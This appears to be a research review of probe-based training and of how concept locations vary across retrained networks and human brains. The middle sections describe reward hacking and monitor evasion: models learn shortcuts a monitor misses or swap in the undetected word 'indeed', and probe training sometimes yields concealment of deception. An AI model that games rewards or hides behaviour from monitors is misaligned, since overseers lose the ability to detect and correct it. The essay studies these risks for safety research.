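They also checked whether the model had exploited loopholes in its training. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't become vaguer. Gemini preferred its answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time, and scores on standard benchmarks changed little. In a test with one seed, the reward probes chose repairs equally well when they read the trained model instead of the frozen copy, so training had not changed these features enough to affect these choices. Gemini supplied both the training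 labels and the final grades, so any errors the researchers missed when they audited its judgements by hand could affect both.

### Do fresh probes still work?

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, compared a penalty in the loss with a method that doesn't differentiate the probe. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, respond to toxic comments from online discussions. A separate text classifier labelled the responses, and the researchers fitted each probe to the average activations of one layer on 500 responses.

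Ten probes fitted to different sets of responses had an average pairwise cosine similarity of only 0.25, even though they detected the same concept in the same layer of the same network. The direction of a probe therefore depends heavily on its training examples. Two probes from networks with different seeds could point in different directions because of their training examples as well as differences between the networks.

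Wehner and Fritz tested the penalty by training the model to predict toxic comments while penalising a high probe score, to see whether it could learn from the text without becoming more toxic. In the other method, *preference training*, the model wrote five responses to each prompt. They used the probe to select the least and most toxic responses, then trained the model to make the least toxic one more likely relative to the most toxic one. For comparison, they also selected the responses with the text classifier instead of the probe.

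The model gave toxic responses 22% to 23% of the time before training. The last three columns of the table give the AUROC of the probes used in training, other probes fitted before training, and new probes fitted after it.

| Training | Toxic responses | Training probes | Other old probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from the text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
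| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic text, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic text, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic text, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Fresh probes could still detect toxicity after every kind of training on probes. Detection fell most after training with the text classifier, which never used the model's activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing responses with a probe encourages the model to preserve the distinction the probe makes, but they did not test this explanation. With the penalty, the training probes lost a little accuracy and a fresh probe recovered it, as one would expect if the feature had moved slightly.

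These results are noisy. Each row comes from one training run, and each toxicity rate is based on 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three responses. AUROC also does not depend on the monitor's threshold. Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty lowered the probe's scores for both toxic and harmless responses while mostly preserving their order. A monitor that kept its old threshold could then miss more toxic responses even though its AUROC had barely changed.

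### Selecting for what the detector misses

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave the standard objection to this kind of training: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

This can happen without any gradient through the detector. Suppose a dishonest response earns one point more than an honest one, and the detector subtracts three points whenever it flags the dishonesty. Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty of strength β for departing from the original model. The best policy under that penalty gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β), where π₀ is the original model's probability and *R* is the reward.

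| Response | Reward | Original model | Trained, β = 0.5 | Trained, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 90% | 92% | 38% |
| Dishonest, detected | −2 | 9% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Dishonest, missed | 1 | 1% | 8% | 62% |

With β = 0.5, total dishonesty falls from 10% to 8%, but the detector misses nearly all of it. With β = 0.2, most responses are dishonest, and someone relying on the detector would think the problem had disappeared. The outcome also depends on the extra point that dishonesty earns. Without it, the share of missed dishonesty would stay at about 1%.

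*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect with monitors that read a model's text. In one exercise, a small language model earned a point for answering a simple question and an unintended bonus for using emphatic words. The monitor could detect "actually", "exactly" and "quite", but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised the words it detected, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently.

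Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique" in 2025. He argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, because they need the tools that read its internal process to detect misbehavior. If training teaches the model to defeat those tools, they will fail when developers most need them.

Some interpretability researchers think the ban goes too far. They point out that all training rewards an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that whether internal features make worse proxies than outputs is an empirical question. Some goals may be easier to specify internally, such as acting well for the right reasons and not because someone is watching. They also expect gradient descent to favour whatever is easiest to learn, so a fairly weak probe may be enough if behaving well is easier to learn than evading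 the probe. They worry more about refitting the probe throughout training, since the model could learn to represent the concept in a form that no simple probe can read.

Critics replied in 2026 that the priority is to keep a detector that training hasn't touched. A developer who trains on outputs can still look for hidden problems in the activations, but one who trains on the activations and then finds no problem there can't easily tell whether training removed the problem or moved it. These critics also expect companies to assume that a profitable technique is safe until proven otherwise. Defenders answer that there are many ways to read activations, and that breaking one doesn't necessarily break the others. Several people on both sides accept training on some internal measures if developers reserve sufficiently different ones for testing.

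The toxicity experiment gives the defenders some support, but toxicity is visible in the output, and the model could easily be polite instead. For deception, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026) found that training against probes sometimes produced honesty and sometimes concealment.

### Byrnes's learned readouts

Byrnes proposes that the brain solves the innate-readout problem with a biological version of the same method, by fitting its own probes. For example, a hardwired circuit could react to a sign of another person's distress, such as crying, and its reaction could train a readout of whatever the cortex is representing at the time. The readout could later respond to the thought of a friend in trouble, even when there is no crying to hear.

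A simple learning rule, which is an illustration and not Byrnes's own model, shows why the readout doesn't need to know the location beforehand. Start with **w** = 0. At each moment, let *g* be the strength of the innate reaction and **h** the cortical activity, and add

η(*g* − **w** · **h**)**h**

to **w**, where η is a small step size. Now suppose a second brain has the same activity rotated by *Q*. Both readouts start at zero. If the second readout equals *Q***w** at some moment, its score is (*Q***w**) · (*Q***h**) = **w** · **h**, so it makes the same error as the first, and its next change is the first readout's change rotated by *Q*. The two readouts therefore give the same scores throughout life. The genome only has to supply *g*, which comes from a circuit in a known place.

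The brain's reward can then depend on a learned concept, which seems to raise the problem that Yudkowsky describes. Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees that simply training a language model this way is almost certainly a bad idea. But he argues that brains avoid the most direct form of the problem because they store and update beliefs and desires separately. In his simplified picture, beliefs change to improve predictions, while desires are a learned linear function that scores each thought or plan as good or bad. Reward changes this scoring function but doesn't directly change the beliefs that the readout examines, so it creates no gradient that would hide a belief from the readout.

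Prasad and colleagues' experiment has similar protection, because the probes read a frozen copy of Gemma that the reward can't alter. But the frozen copy can't learn anything new, whereas beliefs in Byrnes's account keep improving through prediction.

Byrnes corrected part of his argument on 13 February 2026. A system might already have two deceptive plans, one that triggers an alarm and one that doesn't. Prediction errors don't create the second plan or push the system towards it, but if the system happens to try that plan and is rewarded, it will repeat it more often. It might also reach such a plan gradually if intermediate plans earn some reward. This is the selection effect in the table above, and separating beliefs from desires doesn't prevent it. Byrnes still considers the arrangement much safer than the language-model version because reward can't directly rewrite the beliefs.

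He doesn't think the human system is especially robust either. He suggests that people who find an innate social reaction overwhelming may learn to turn their attention away from whatever triggers it, while still understanding the situation perfectly well. Their belief about the situation then remains accurate but loses much of its connection to desire.

In an artificial network, it is hard to find anything that corresponds to the two parts. A reader of Byrnes's post proposed using *gradient routing* to send the updates from such rewards only to the weights responsible for desires, but added that it isn't clear whether such weights exist. Gradient routing can also assign a location to a concept before training begins.

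### Reserving weights for a concept

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls which weights can learn from which examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for removing unwanted knowledge. Before training, the developer reserves some attention heads and neurons in every layer. Examples labelled as containing the unwanted knowledge pass through the whole network but change only the reserved weights, because the method sets the gradients of all other weights to zero. On examples confidently labelled as free of that knowledge, the method switches the reserved weights off, which teaches the rest of the network to work without them. Unlabelled examples train all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

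In a model with 64 million weights trained on stories in English and Spanish, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. Removing the reserved heads and neurons greatly weakened the model's Spanish, even when many of the Spanish training stories were unlabelled. Unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights, perhaps because those weights already processed Spanish and refining them was the easiest way to improve. As model size rose from 8 million to 64 million weights, less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network.

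Shilov and colleagues then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. This gave a better balance between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge than filtering out biology articles did. It also slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. Restoring the knowledge by fine-tuning on biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 13 million after a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. It also took 92 million tokens after strict filtering, which removed articles on subjects such as medicine and chemistry as well as biology.

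Ward and colleagues adapt the idea to reinforcement learning with a faulty reward. They add two groups of neurons to each layer of a trained model, one to keep and one to discard. Responses that a monitor flags train only the discard group, while other responses train both groups. Some extra training uses only the keep group, usually on problems that offer no shortcut. The monitor never lowers the reward, so evading it does not increase the reward.

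The researchers tested this on Qwen3-8B with arithmetic puzzles that the model could pass using several kinds of shortcut, only one of which the monitor detected. With an ordinary penalty, the model stopped using the detected shortcut but used another on about 26% of problems. With gradient routing, it used the detected shortcut on up to 38% of problems during training, but almost all shortcuts disappeared when the researchers removed the discard group. On a version of the puzzles without shortcuts, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers trained the model without routing and then removed one group, it still used shortcuts on about 22% of problems.

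The model may never have developed the undetected shortcuts because it was already earning the reward with the detected one. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks and simple rule-based monitors for which penalties were known to fail. The method can lose useful skills that the discard group has learned, and it has no honest solutions to reinforce if the model uses shortcuts on every problem. A larger test on Qwen3-32B used recorded examples instead of reinforcement learning. The resulting model never took a shortcut in 99 tasks, even when told to look for one, but the researchers trained it with only one seed.

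These methods determine which weights learn from a concept's examples, as the large fixed offsets in small image classifiers helped determine which neuron learned a feature. They don't provide a way to read the concept from the neurons' activity. Each new seed can still arrange the reserved neurons in a different order, and those neurons can also learn other things from unlabelled text. A developer could try monitoring the group's total activity, which doesn't depend on the order, but neither study tested whether this would detect the concept.

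### Giving each concept a numbered slot

A *concept bottleneck* does provide a readout. It makes a network express part of its activation as a list of named concepts before producing an output. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built one into Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output layer, the model replaces its activation with

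**h̄** = Σ *k*ᵢ**K**ᵢ + Σ *u*ⱼ**U**ⱼ + **ε**.

Each *k*ᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for a labelled concept, and the vector **K**ᵢ is that concept's direction. The second sum covers unlabelled concepts, and **ε** is the remainder. The score for an output token is the dot product of **h̄** with the token's output weights **W**_y, so labelled concept *i* contributes exactly *k*ᵢ**K**ᵢ · **W**_y.

Training needs labels on an enormous scale. Madsen and colleagues used language models to compile more than 33,000 concepts, then trained an annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens of text. The labels apply to chunks of roughly 150 to 256 tokens and don't specify which token expresses the concept. The model therefore combines its scores for the tokens in a chunk as

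1 − Π(1 − *k*ᵢ,ₜ),

which is the probability that the concept appears at least once if one treats the tokens as independent. Two tokens with scores of 0.5, for example, give 0.75. A term in the loss then compares the result with the chunk's label.

The labels determine which concept each slot represents, just as they determined which output map represented cats in Mehrer and colleagues' image classifiers. If slot 500 stands for trees, it should do so in every training run, although each run learns its own direction **K**₅₀₀ and its own way of computing the score. Before training starts, a developer could therefore write a reward function that refers to slot 500. The early scores would be unreliable, so Madsen and colleagues first feed the model the correct labels in place of its own scores, then rely more on the scores as they improve.

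The concept module accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. The model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models', but those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training, so the difference doesn't isolate the module's effect. In smaller comparisons with and without the module, Madsen and colleagues found that it reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale.

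Earlier bottlenecks often lost more. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model restricted to predefined concepts may have to discard information it needs. Steerling-8B avoids this by adding the unlabelled concepts and the remainder, but information can then bypass the labelled concepts. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of each prediction passes through concepts, but they count labelled and unlabelled concepts together, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the labelled concepts account for most of the prediction.

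A slot can also encode information beyond the concept it is named for, which is called *concept leakage*. In the paper's example, a slot for sports also encodes information about gender. Training separates the labelled and unlabelled parts only by discouraging linear correlations between them, so they can still overlap in other ways. If a later reward penalised one slot, the network might learn to encode the same information in an unlabelled one, and the objection to training on detectors would apply again.

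Choosing a slot in advance also requires labels for the right concept. Labelled passages about lying can teach a slot to recognise lying in text, but not the network's own intention to deceive. Stories about liars have the same limit when they are used to fit an alignment map.

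## Where seeds resemble individual brains and where they do not

The location of a concept can vary between retrained networks, as it can between people. That doesn't show that networks differ from one another in the way people do. To test whether they do, some researchers give people and networks the same task and compare the variation among people with the variation among networks.

### Sixty people and sixty networks

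In *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025) used three visual tasks, in which 36 people sorted objects into 16 categories, 60 recognised digits, and 20 judged the tilt of a striped patch. For each task, they chose several architectures and trained as many copies of each as there were people. The copies started from different random weights and reached similar overall accuracy.

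On new images, the copies differed in accuracy, confidence, response time and bias towards particular answers. As with people, some copies reliably performed better than others, and some kept favouring the same answers. When Fung and colleagues correlated the copies' behaviour image by image, the average correlation between two copies ranged from 0.203 to 0.836 across behavioural measures, so the seed affected some aspects of behaviour much more than others.

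Most image classifiers do the same amount of computation for easy and hard images, so they have no response times to compare with people's. Rafiei, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *The neural network RTNet exhibits the signatures of human perceptual decision-making*, addressed this with a network that processes each image repeatedly. RTNet stores a probability distribution for each weight and draws new weights at every step, so its evidence varies from step to step (*Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation*). A second module adds up the evidence until one answer is far enough ahead.

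*Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* (2025) used the digit task again, with 60 copies of each of three architectures, and compared every copy with every person. Some copies consistently resembled particular people. A copy that matched someone on one measure, such as accuracy, tended to match them on confidence and response time too. Using these matches improved predictions of individual people's responses. Fung describes the result, which comes from a workshop paper, as early evidence.

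The matches could mean that a copy and a person have come to see digits in a similar way, or only that they have similar levels of skill. A network or person that is slightly worse than the rest will tend to be less accurate, less confident and slower. Pairing a network with a person of similar skill would therefore improve predictions on all three measures, even if the two had nothing else in common. Ruling this out would require showing that the matches remain after subtracting each individual's average performance.

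Some similarities between people and networks come from the learning process and have little to do with individuals. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports that when people and 63 networks had to learn a sorting rule with exceptions, both groups learned the rule first. The networks passed 60% accuracy on ordinary items after a median of 48 trials and on exceptions after 144. Five never reached 60% on the exceptions, but the order was otherwise much the same across networks.

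### Is a seed more like a trait or a mood?

Psychologists distinguish traits, which are lasting differences between people, from states such as tiredness. Peng, Chow and Palmeri (2026) argue in *Exploring Individual Differences in DNN Representations* that changing a network's starting weights and the order of the images produces differences comparable to those between states. On this view, a network model of lasting human differences has to produce larger differences than changing the seed does.

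Their 2026 study looked for such differences in 19 image models from several families. They altered pictures in ways that kept classification performance above 95%, then measured how much the distances between a model's responses changed. Model architecture accounted for 96.5% of the variance in these changes, the choice of alterations for 2.3%, and the choice of pictures for 1.3%. Most pairs of models also differed from each other by more than the difference caused by altering the pictures or choosing new ones from the same categories.

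The 96.5% figure doesn't compare architectures with seeds, because the study didn't retrain each model from several seeds. The models also differed in their training (CLIP, for example, learned from captioned pictures), so "architecture" includes some differences in experience. A Vanderbilt dissertation, *Modeling Individual Differences in High-Level Visual Cognition Using DNNs*, treats architecture and experience separately and varies training to create individual differences in simulated categorisation.

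Fung's results and the Vanderbilt argument are compatible. A seed's effect is like a trait because it lasts as long as the network does, but it may still be smaller than the differences between people that psychologists want to explain. Neither comparison measures location.

### Mapping one animal's neurons onto another's

Neuroscientists face a similar choice of measure when they compare a network with a brain. Even two real brains may fail a test that requires single neurons to match, while almost any model may pass one that allows any map between them. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, propose basing the choice on how well animals' responses predict each other. They define the *inter-animal transform class* as the strictest set of functions that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible.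 A model then has to match the animals under the same kind of map.

Thobani and colleagues first looked for this class of maps among copies of AlexNet trained with different starting weights and data orders. Linear maps between copies predicted activations only moderately well in the middle layers, but the totals that neurons compute before applying their nonlinearity were nearly linearly related at every layer. The nonlinearity partly disrupted this relationship and the next layer's totals restored it, a pattern they call *zippering*.

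Their networks used the softplus function, σ(*z*) = log(1 + *e*^*z*), a smooth version of ReLU. Raising a total from 3 to 4 raises the output by 0.97, but raising it from −4 to −3 raises the output by only 0.03. A linear map has to treat the two cases alike. The *zippering transform* instead predicts the second network's activations **y** from the first network's activations **x** by

**ŷ** = σ(*A*σ⁻¹(**x**) + **b**).

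The method undoes the nonlinearity, applies a fitted linear map and then reapplies the nonlinearity. It worked about as well as a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns, so it left little predictable difference unexplained. This result might also help explain why Li and colleagues couldn't predict neurons well from weighted sums in the middle layers of their AlexNet copies.

A good map must also distinguish between different layers or brain areas. Thobani and colleagues score this with (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is the average dissimilarity to the same area in other individuals and *b* is the average dissimilarity to other areas. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.6, the score is 0.5. One-to-one matching, one of the strictest maps, did badly because it often failed to identify the same layer in two networks.

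The methods ranked similarly in recordings from 31 mice watching 118 visual stimuli. Matching single neurons was worst at predicting a new mouse's responses from the others', linear regression did better, and an approximate version of the zippering transform did best. In human fMRI, linear regression predicted at least as well as the zippering transform, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to reveal the nonlinearity. These similarities are some of the best evidence that differences between seeds resemble differences between brains. But Thobani and colleagues doubt that changing the starting weights and data order reproduces the real sources of variation between animals.

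Kar and DiCarlo (2025), in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, recorded from inferior temporal cortex, a high-level area for recognising objects, in eight macaques viewing 640 images. Some neurons had near-identical counterparts in other monkeys, but many did not. Linear maps from one monkey to another explained about 60% of the variance, even after an extrapolation corrected for the limited number of neurons. The unexplained variance suggests nonlinear differences between monkeys, which could include zippering.

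Zippering also makes it harder to transfer a readout of firing rates from one animal to another. A linear readout in one animal generally corresponds to a nonlinear one in another, so even well-chosen weights would lose some accuracy.

Fitted maps can also make a poor model look good. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that accurate predictions after flexible fitting may not reflect shared representations. Thobani and colleagues reduce this risk by predicting in both directions. Suppose only half of a model's features exist in the brain. A map from the model to the brain can give the extra features no weight, but a map from the brain to the model can't predict them. In human data, mapping from brain to model separated models that had scored about equally in the usual direction.

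### Should models vary as much as animals do?

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) use the differences between animals as a standard for models in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Researchers choose a measure of dissimilarity and use it to compare every pair of animals, then to compare the model with each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of values and the model is not systematically further from the animals than they are from one another. A model meant to represent the whole organism must also behave like the animals.

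Feather and colleagues cite studies of macaque inferior temporal cortex, mouse visual cortex and human fMRI data in which models were about 90% as similar to individual brains as the brains were to each other. In a frontal area of the macaque brain, the best models fell far short of that level.

With few animals or noisy recordings, the statistical test may miss a real difference, so a model can pass too easily. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend larger datasets. A model can also be more similar to each animal than the animals are to one another because it resembles their average. If every brain differs from the average by a distance *d*, in unrelated directions, two brains are about 1.4*d* apart, but a model that matches the average is *d* from each.

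The basic test does not measure whether retrained copies of the model differ as much as animals do. Suppose any two monkeys are 0.4 apart and a model is 0.4 from each of them. The model passes, even if ten copies of it trained from different seeds are only 0.1 apart. For models meant to explain individual variation, Feather and colleagues suggest a higher standard, under which the copies should vary as much as animals do.

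Networks trained from different seeds can resemble the brain equally closely and still differ greatly from each other, so one can't infer how much they vary from their similarity to the brain. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) trained networks from five seeds with each of several learning rules and compared them with human fMRI. In the first two areas of visual cortex, the similarity scores had a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.001 to 0.006. Mehrer and colleagues instead compared networks directly with each other and found large differences.

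### What networks and brains have in common

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked whether the features that recur across networks are also the ones that resemble brains. They trained 20 copies of a ResNet from different seeds and split each layer's activity into principal components, giving 36,596 dimensions in all. For each dimension *d*, they used linear regression to predict its values from another network's activations and averaged the accuracy over the other networks:

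universality of *d* = average of (*r*_*d*,1, …, *r*_*d*,*m*).

They calculated *brain similarity* in the same way, but with fMRI responses from eight people as the predictors.

Most dimensions had a universality near 0. A small group had a universality close to 1, and these dimensions were also by far the most similar to the brain. The result held at every depth, as well as for 19 networks with different architectures and nine trained on different tasks. Untrained networks also had some universal dimensions, because even random filters pick up regularities in natural images, but those dimensions resembled the brain much less. Learning therefore seems to produce most of the overlap between networks and brains.

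Chen and Bonner could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its overall similarity to the brain. Such similarity scores mostly reflect high-variance directions, so they can miss other dimensions that people share. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that, after hyperalignment, people shared activity across dimensions spanning nearly four orders of magnitude. Nobody has compared seeds and people on the same scale for these shared dimensions, so it isn't clear which vary more.

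The universal dimensions may include useful concepts. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that universal dimensions are easier to interpret than model-specific ones, depend more on conceptual properties of images, and predict macaque recordings and human similarity judgements. A developer could reasonably expect to find such a dimension in the next network, but the universality score, like CKA, does not show where in the network it is.

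### Genes, anatomy and experience

A seed changes a network's starting weights and sometimes the order of its training data. People also differ in genes, anatomy and experience. Thobani and colleagues cite estimates that the number of neurons in the neocortex varies between people by up to a factor of two, and that even the number of functionally identified areas can vary. Gallant Lab's *Individual differences shape conceptual representation in the brain* (2025) reports that maps of concepts differ reliably between people in ways that reflect their cognitive traits. These differences make the brain's readout problem harder than a network's, because an innate circuit has to work despite them as well as despite random wiring.

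Petre, Lindquist and Wager (2025), in *Common representations underlie idiosyncratic neural topographies*, found that brains vary in a way that resembles retrained networks. They compared fMRI responses to 23 task conditions in 518 brain regions across 207 pairs of unrelated people. The pattern of distances between task responses was more similar across people than the layout of those responses on the cortex. The difference was largest in association cortex, which combines information from several senses and supports abstract thought.

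Petre and colleagues also used twin data to study where the differences come from. They estimate the heritability of the layout at 0.04 (interval 0.02 to 0.06), meaning that genes account for about 4% of the variation, and that of the distances at 0.01 (interval −0.02 to 0.05). They call the layout highly heritable, though 4% is low, and conclude that the distances are learned. The intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the two differ in heritability.

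Whether seeds resemble people in this respect depends partly on how large engineers make a network's random starting weights. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) found that single neurons responded differently in different trained networks, but the networks shared the same similarities between items only if their starting weights were small.

If brains learn anything like neural networks, even two brains with the same genes and nearly the same experience could end up with different layouts. Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small changes early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge.

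### A shared map of the cortex

Signals from touch, sight and hearing reach roughly the same places in most people's brains, and the primary sensory areas contain orderly maps, which Petre and colleagues describe as innate. An ordinary neural network has no comparable layout for its hidden neurons. The four small language models that Wang and colleagues compared had strikingly similar overall structure, but the attention heads doing a given job were in different positions within their layers from model to model.

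The map that brains share makes it easier to match concepts across individuals, especially concepts close to sensation. It helps less with a concept such as being insulted, which probably depends on association cortex, where layouts vary most between people.

Topographic networks are a partial exception among artificial networks. Each unit has a position on a simulated sheet of cortex, and a term in the loss encourages nearby units to respond alike. In the comparison by Thobani and colleagues, networks with an intermediate setting of this term matched human visual cortex better than networks without it.

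Such a term makes similar units cluster, but it doesn't by itself determine where each cluster forms. If the term depends only on how far apart units are and how similarly they respond, its value stays the same when the whole sheet is reflected. A developer who wanted the face cluster on the left in every run would need something to break that symmetry. In the brain, the arrival points of the sensory nerves help to break it.

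### Neurons that cannot rotate freely

Rotating a transformer's residual stream can leave the network's outputs unchanged, but the same operation on a group of biological neurons would often be impossible. Suppose two neurons fire at rates of (3, 0) for a dog and (0, 3) for a cat. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives (2.12, 2.12) and (−2.12, 2.12). The response to the dog now takes more spikes in total, which uses more energy, and the response to the cat includes a negative firing rate, which no neuron can produce.

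Single neurons in brains should therefore be more meaningful than single coordinates of a residual stream. Kar and DiCarlo's finding that some neurons have near-identical partners in other monkeys supports this. But rotating the neurons inside a transformer's layers also generally changes what the network computes, and in GPT-2 only a few percent of those neurons had close partners in models trained from other seeds. The difference between brains and networks is clearest for the residual stream, which most probes and monitors read.

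This leaves fewer possible arrangements, which makes the brain's problem somewhat easier. Specifying one order for 512 neurons takes about 3,900 bits, far less than specifying a rotation in 512 dimensions. A circuit that learns which cells to read would benefit, but one with fixed connections would still read the wrong ones.

### Noise, and averages over many cells

Researchers can record every activation in a neural network exactly, but brain recordings either cover few cells or, with fMRI, average over a great many. Averaging can hide differences in how neurons are arranged. If a block of tissue contains a neuron that responds to dogs and another that responds to cats, and the two are swapped in a second person, the scanner gives the same reading for both people. Noise, by contrast, makes two recordings differ even when the brains agree.

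Recordings from single cells are less prone to the first error. Neuroscience News reported in November 2025 on a study of epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. The individual neurons differed between patients, but the relationships between the responses to different objects followed a common pattern. Researchers find something similar in retrained networks.

The limits of scanners make it harder for us to know how large the brain's own readout problem is, but they don't change the problem itself, because an innate circuit receives signals from the cells directly. Noise in the cells, however, makes the readout harder. The mouse recordings that Thobani and colleagues used were averages over 50 presentations of each stimulus, while an innate circuit may have to react to a single event. The circuit can compensate by combining many neurons, provided they carry the same signal and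 their noise is largely independent.

### Copying a trained network

A developer can fine-tune a copy of a trained network, which should keep much of the original layout. A child doesn't inherit the connections its parents' brains formed through learning, so every human brain is in this sense trained from scratch. This makes the brain's problem harder than that of a developer who only fine-tunes.

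Natural selection could partly make up for this because it tests similar wiring instructions in an enormous number of brains. Instructions that worked for only one cortical layout would fail in most descendants, while a readout that used something common to all of them could spread. A developer who builds a monitor on one network has no such test, but could approximate it on a small scale by training several seeds and keeping only the readouts that work on all of them.

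### Labels and refitting

Engineers can also train a new probe whenever they train a new network. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) did this with models of the board game Othello and altered versions of the game. The researchers retrained each model from two more seeds and fitted new probes. Across the three seeds, the probes' scores had a standard deviation of at most 0.004. Edits to the models' activations worked less consistently, and in one case a measure of their faithfulness ranged from 0.40 to 0.59 across seeds.

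An innate circuit has no labelled examples, only the signals that reach it, and these are often absent when the concept is present. The brain's problem is therefore much harder than an engineer's for any concept that people can label. Byrnes proposes separate updating of beliefs and desires, which might protect a readout from being gamed but doesn't supply the missing labels.

The engineer's advantage is smaller for a concept such as deceptive intent, because a label for deceptive intent is harder to check than the position on an Othello board.
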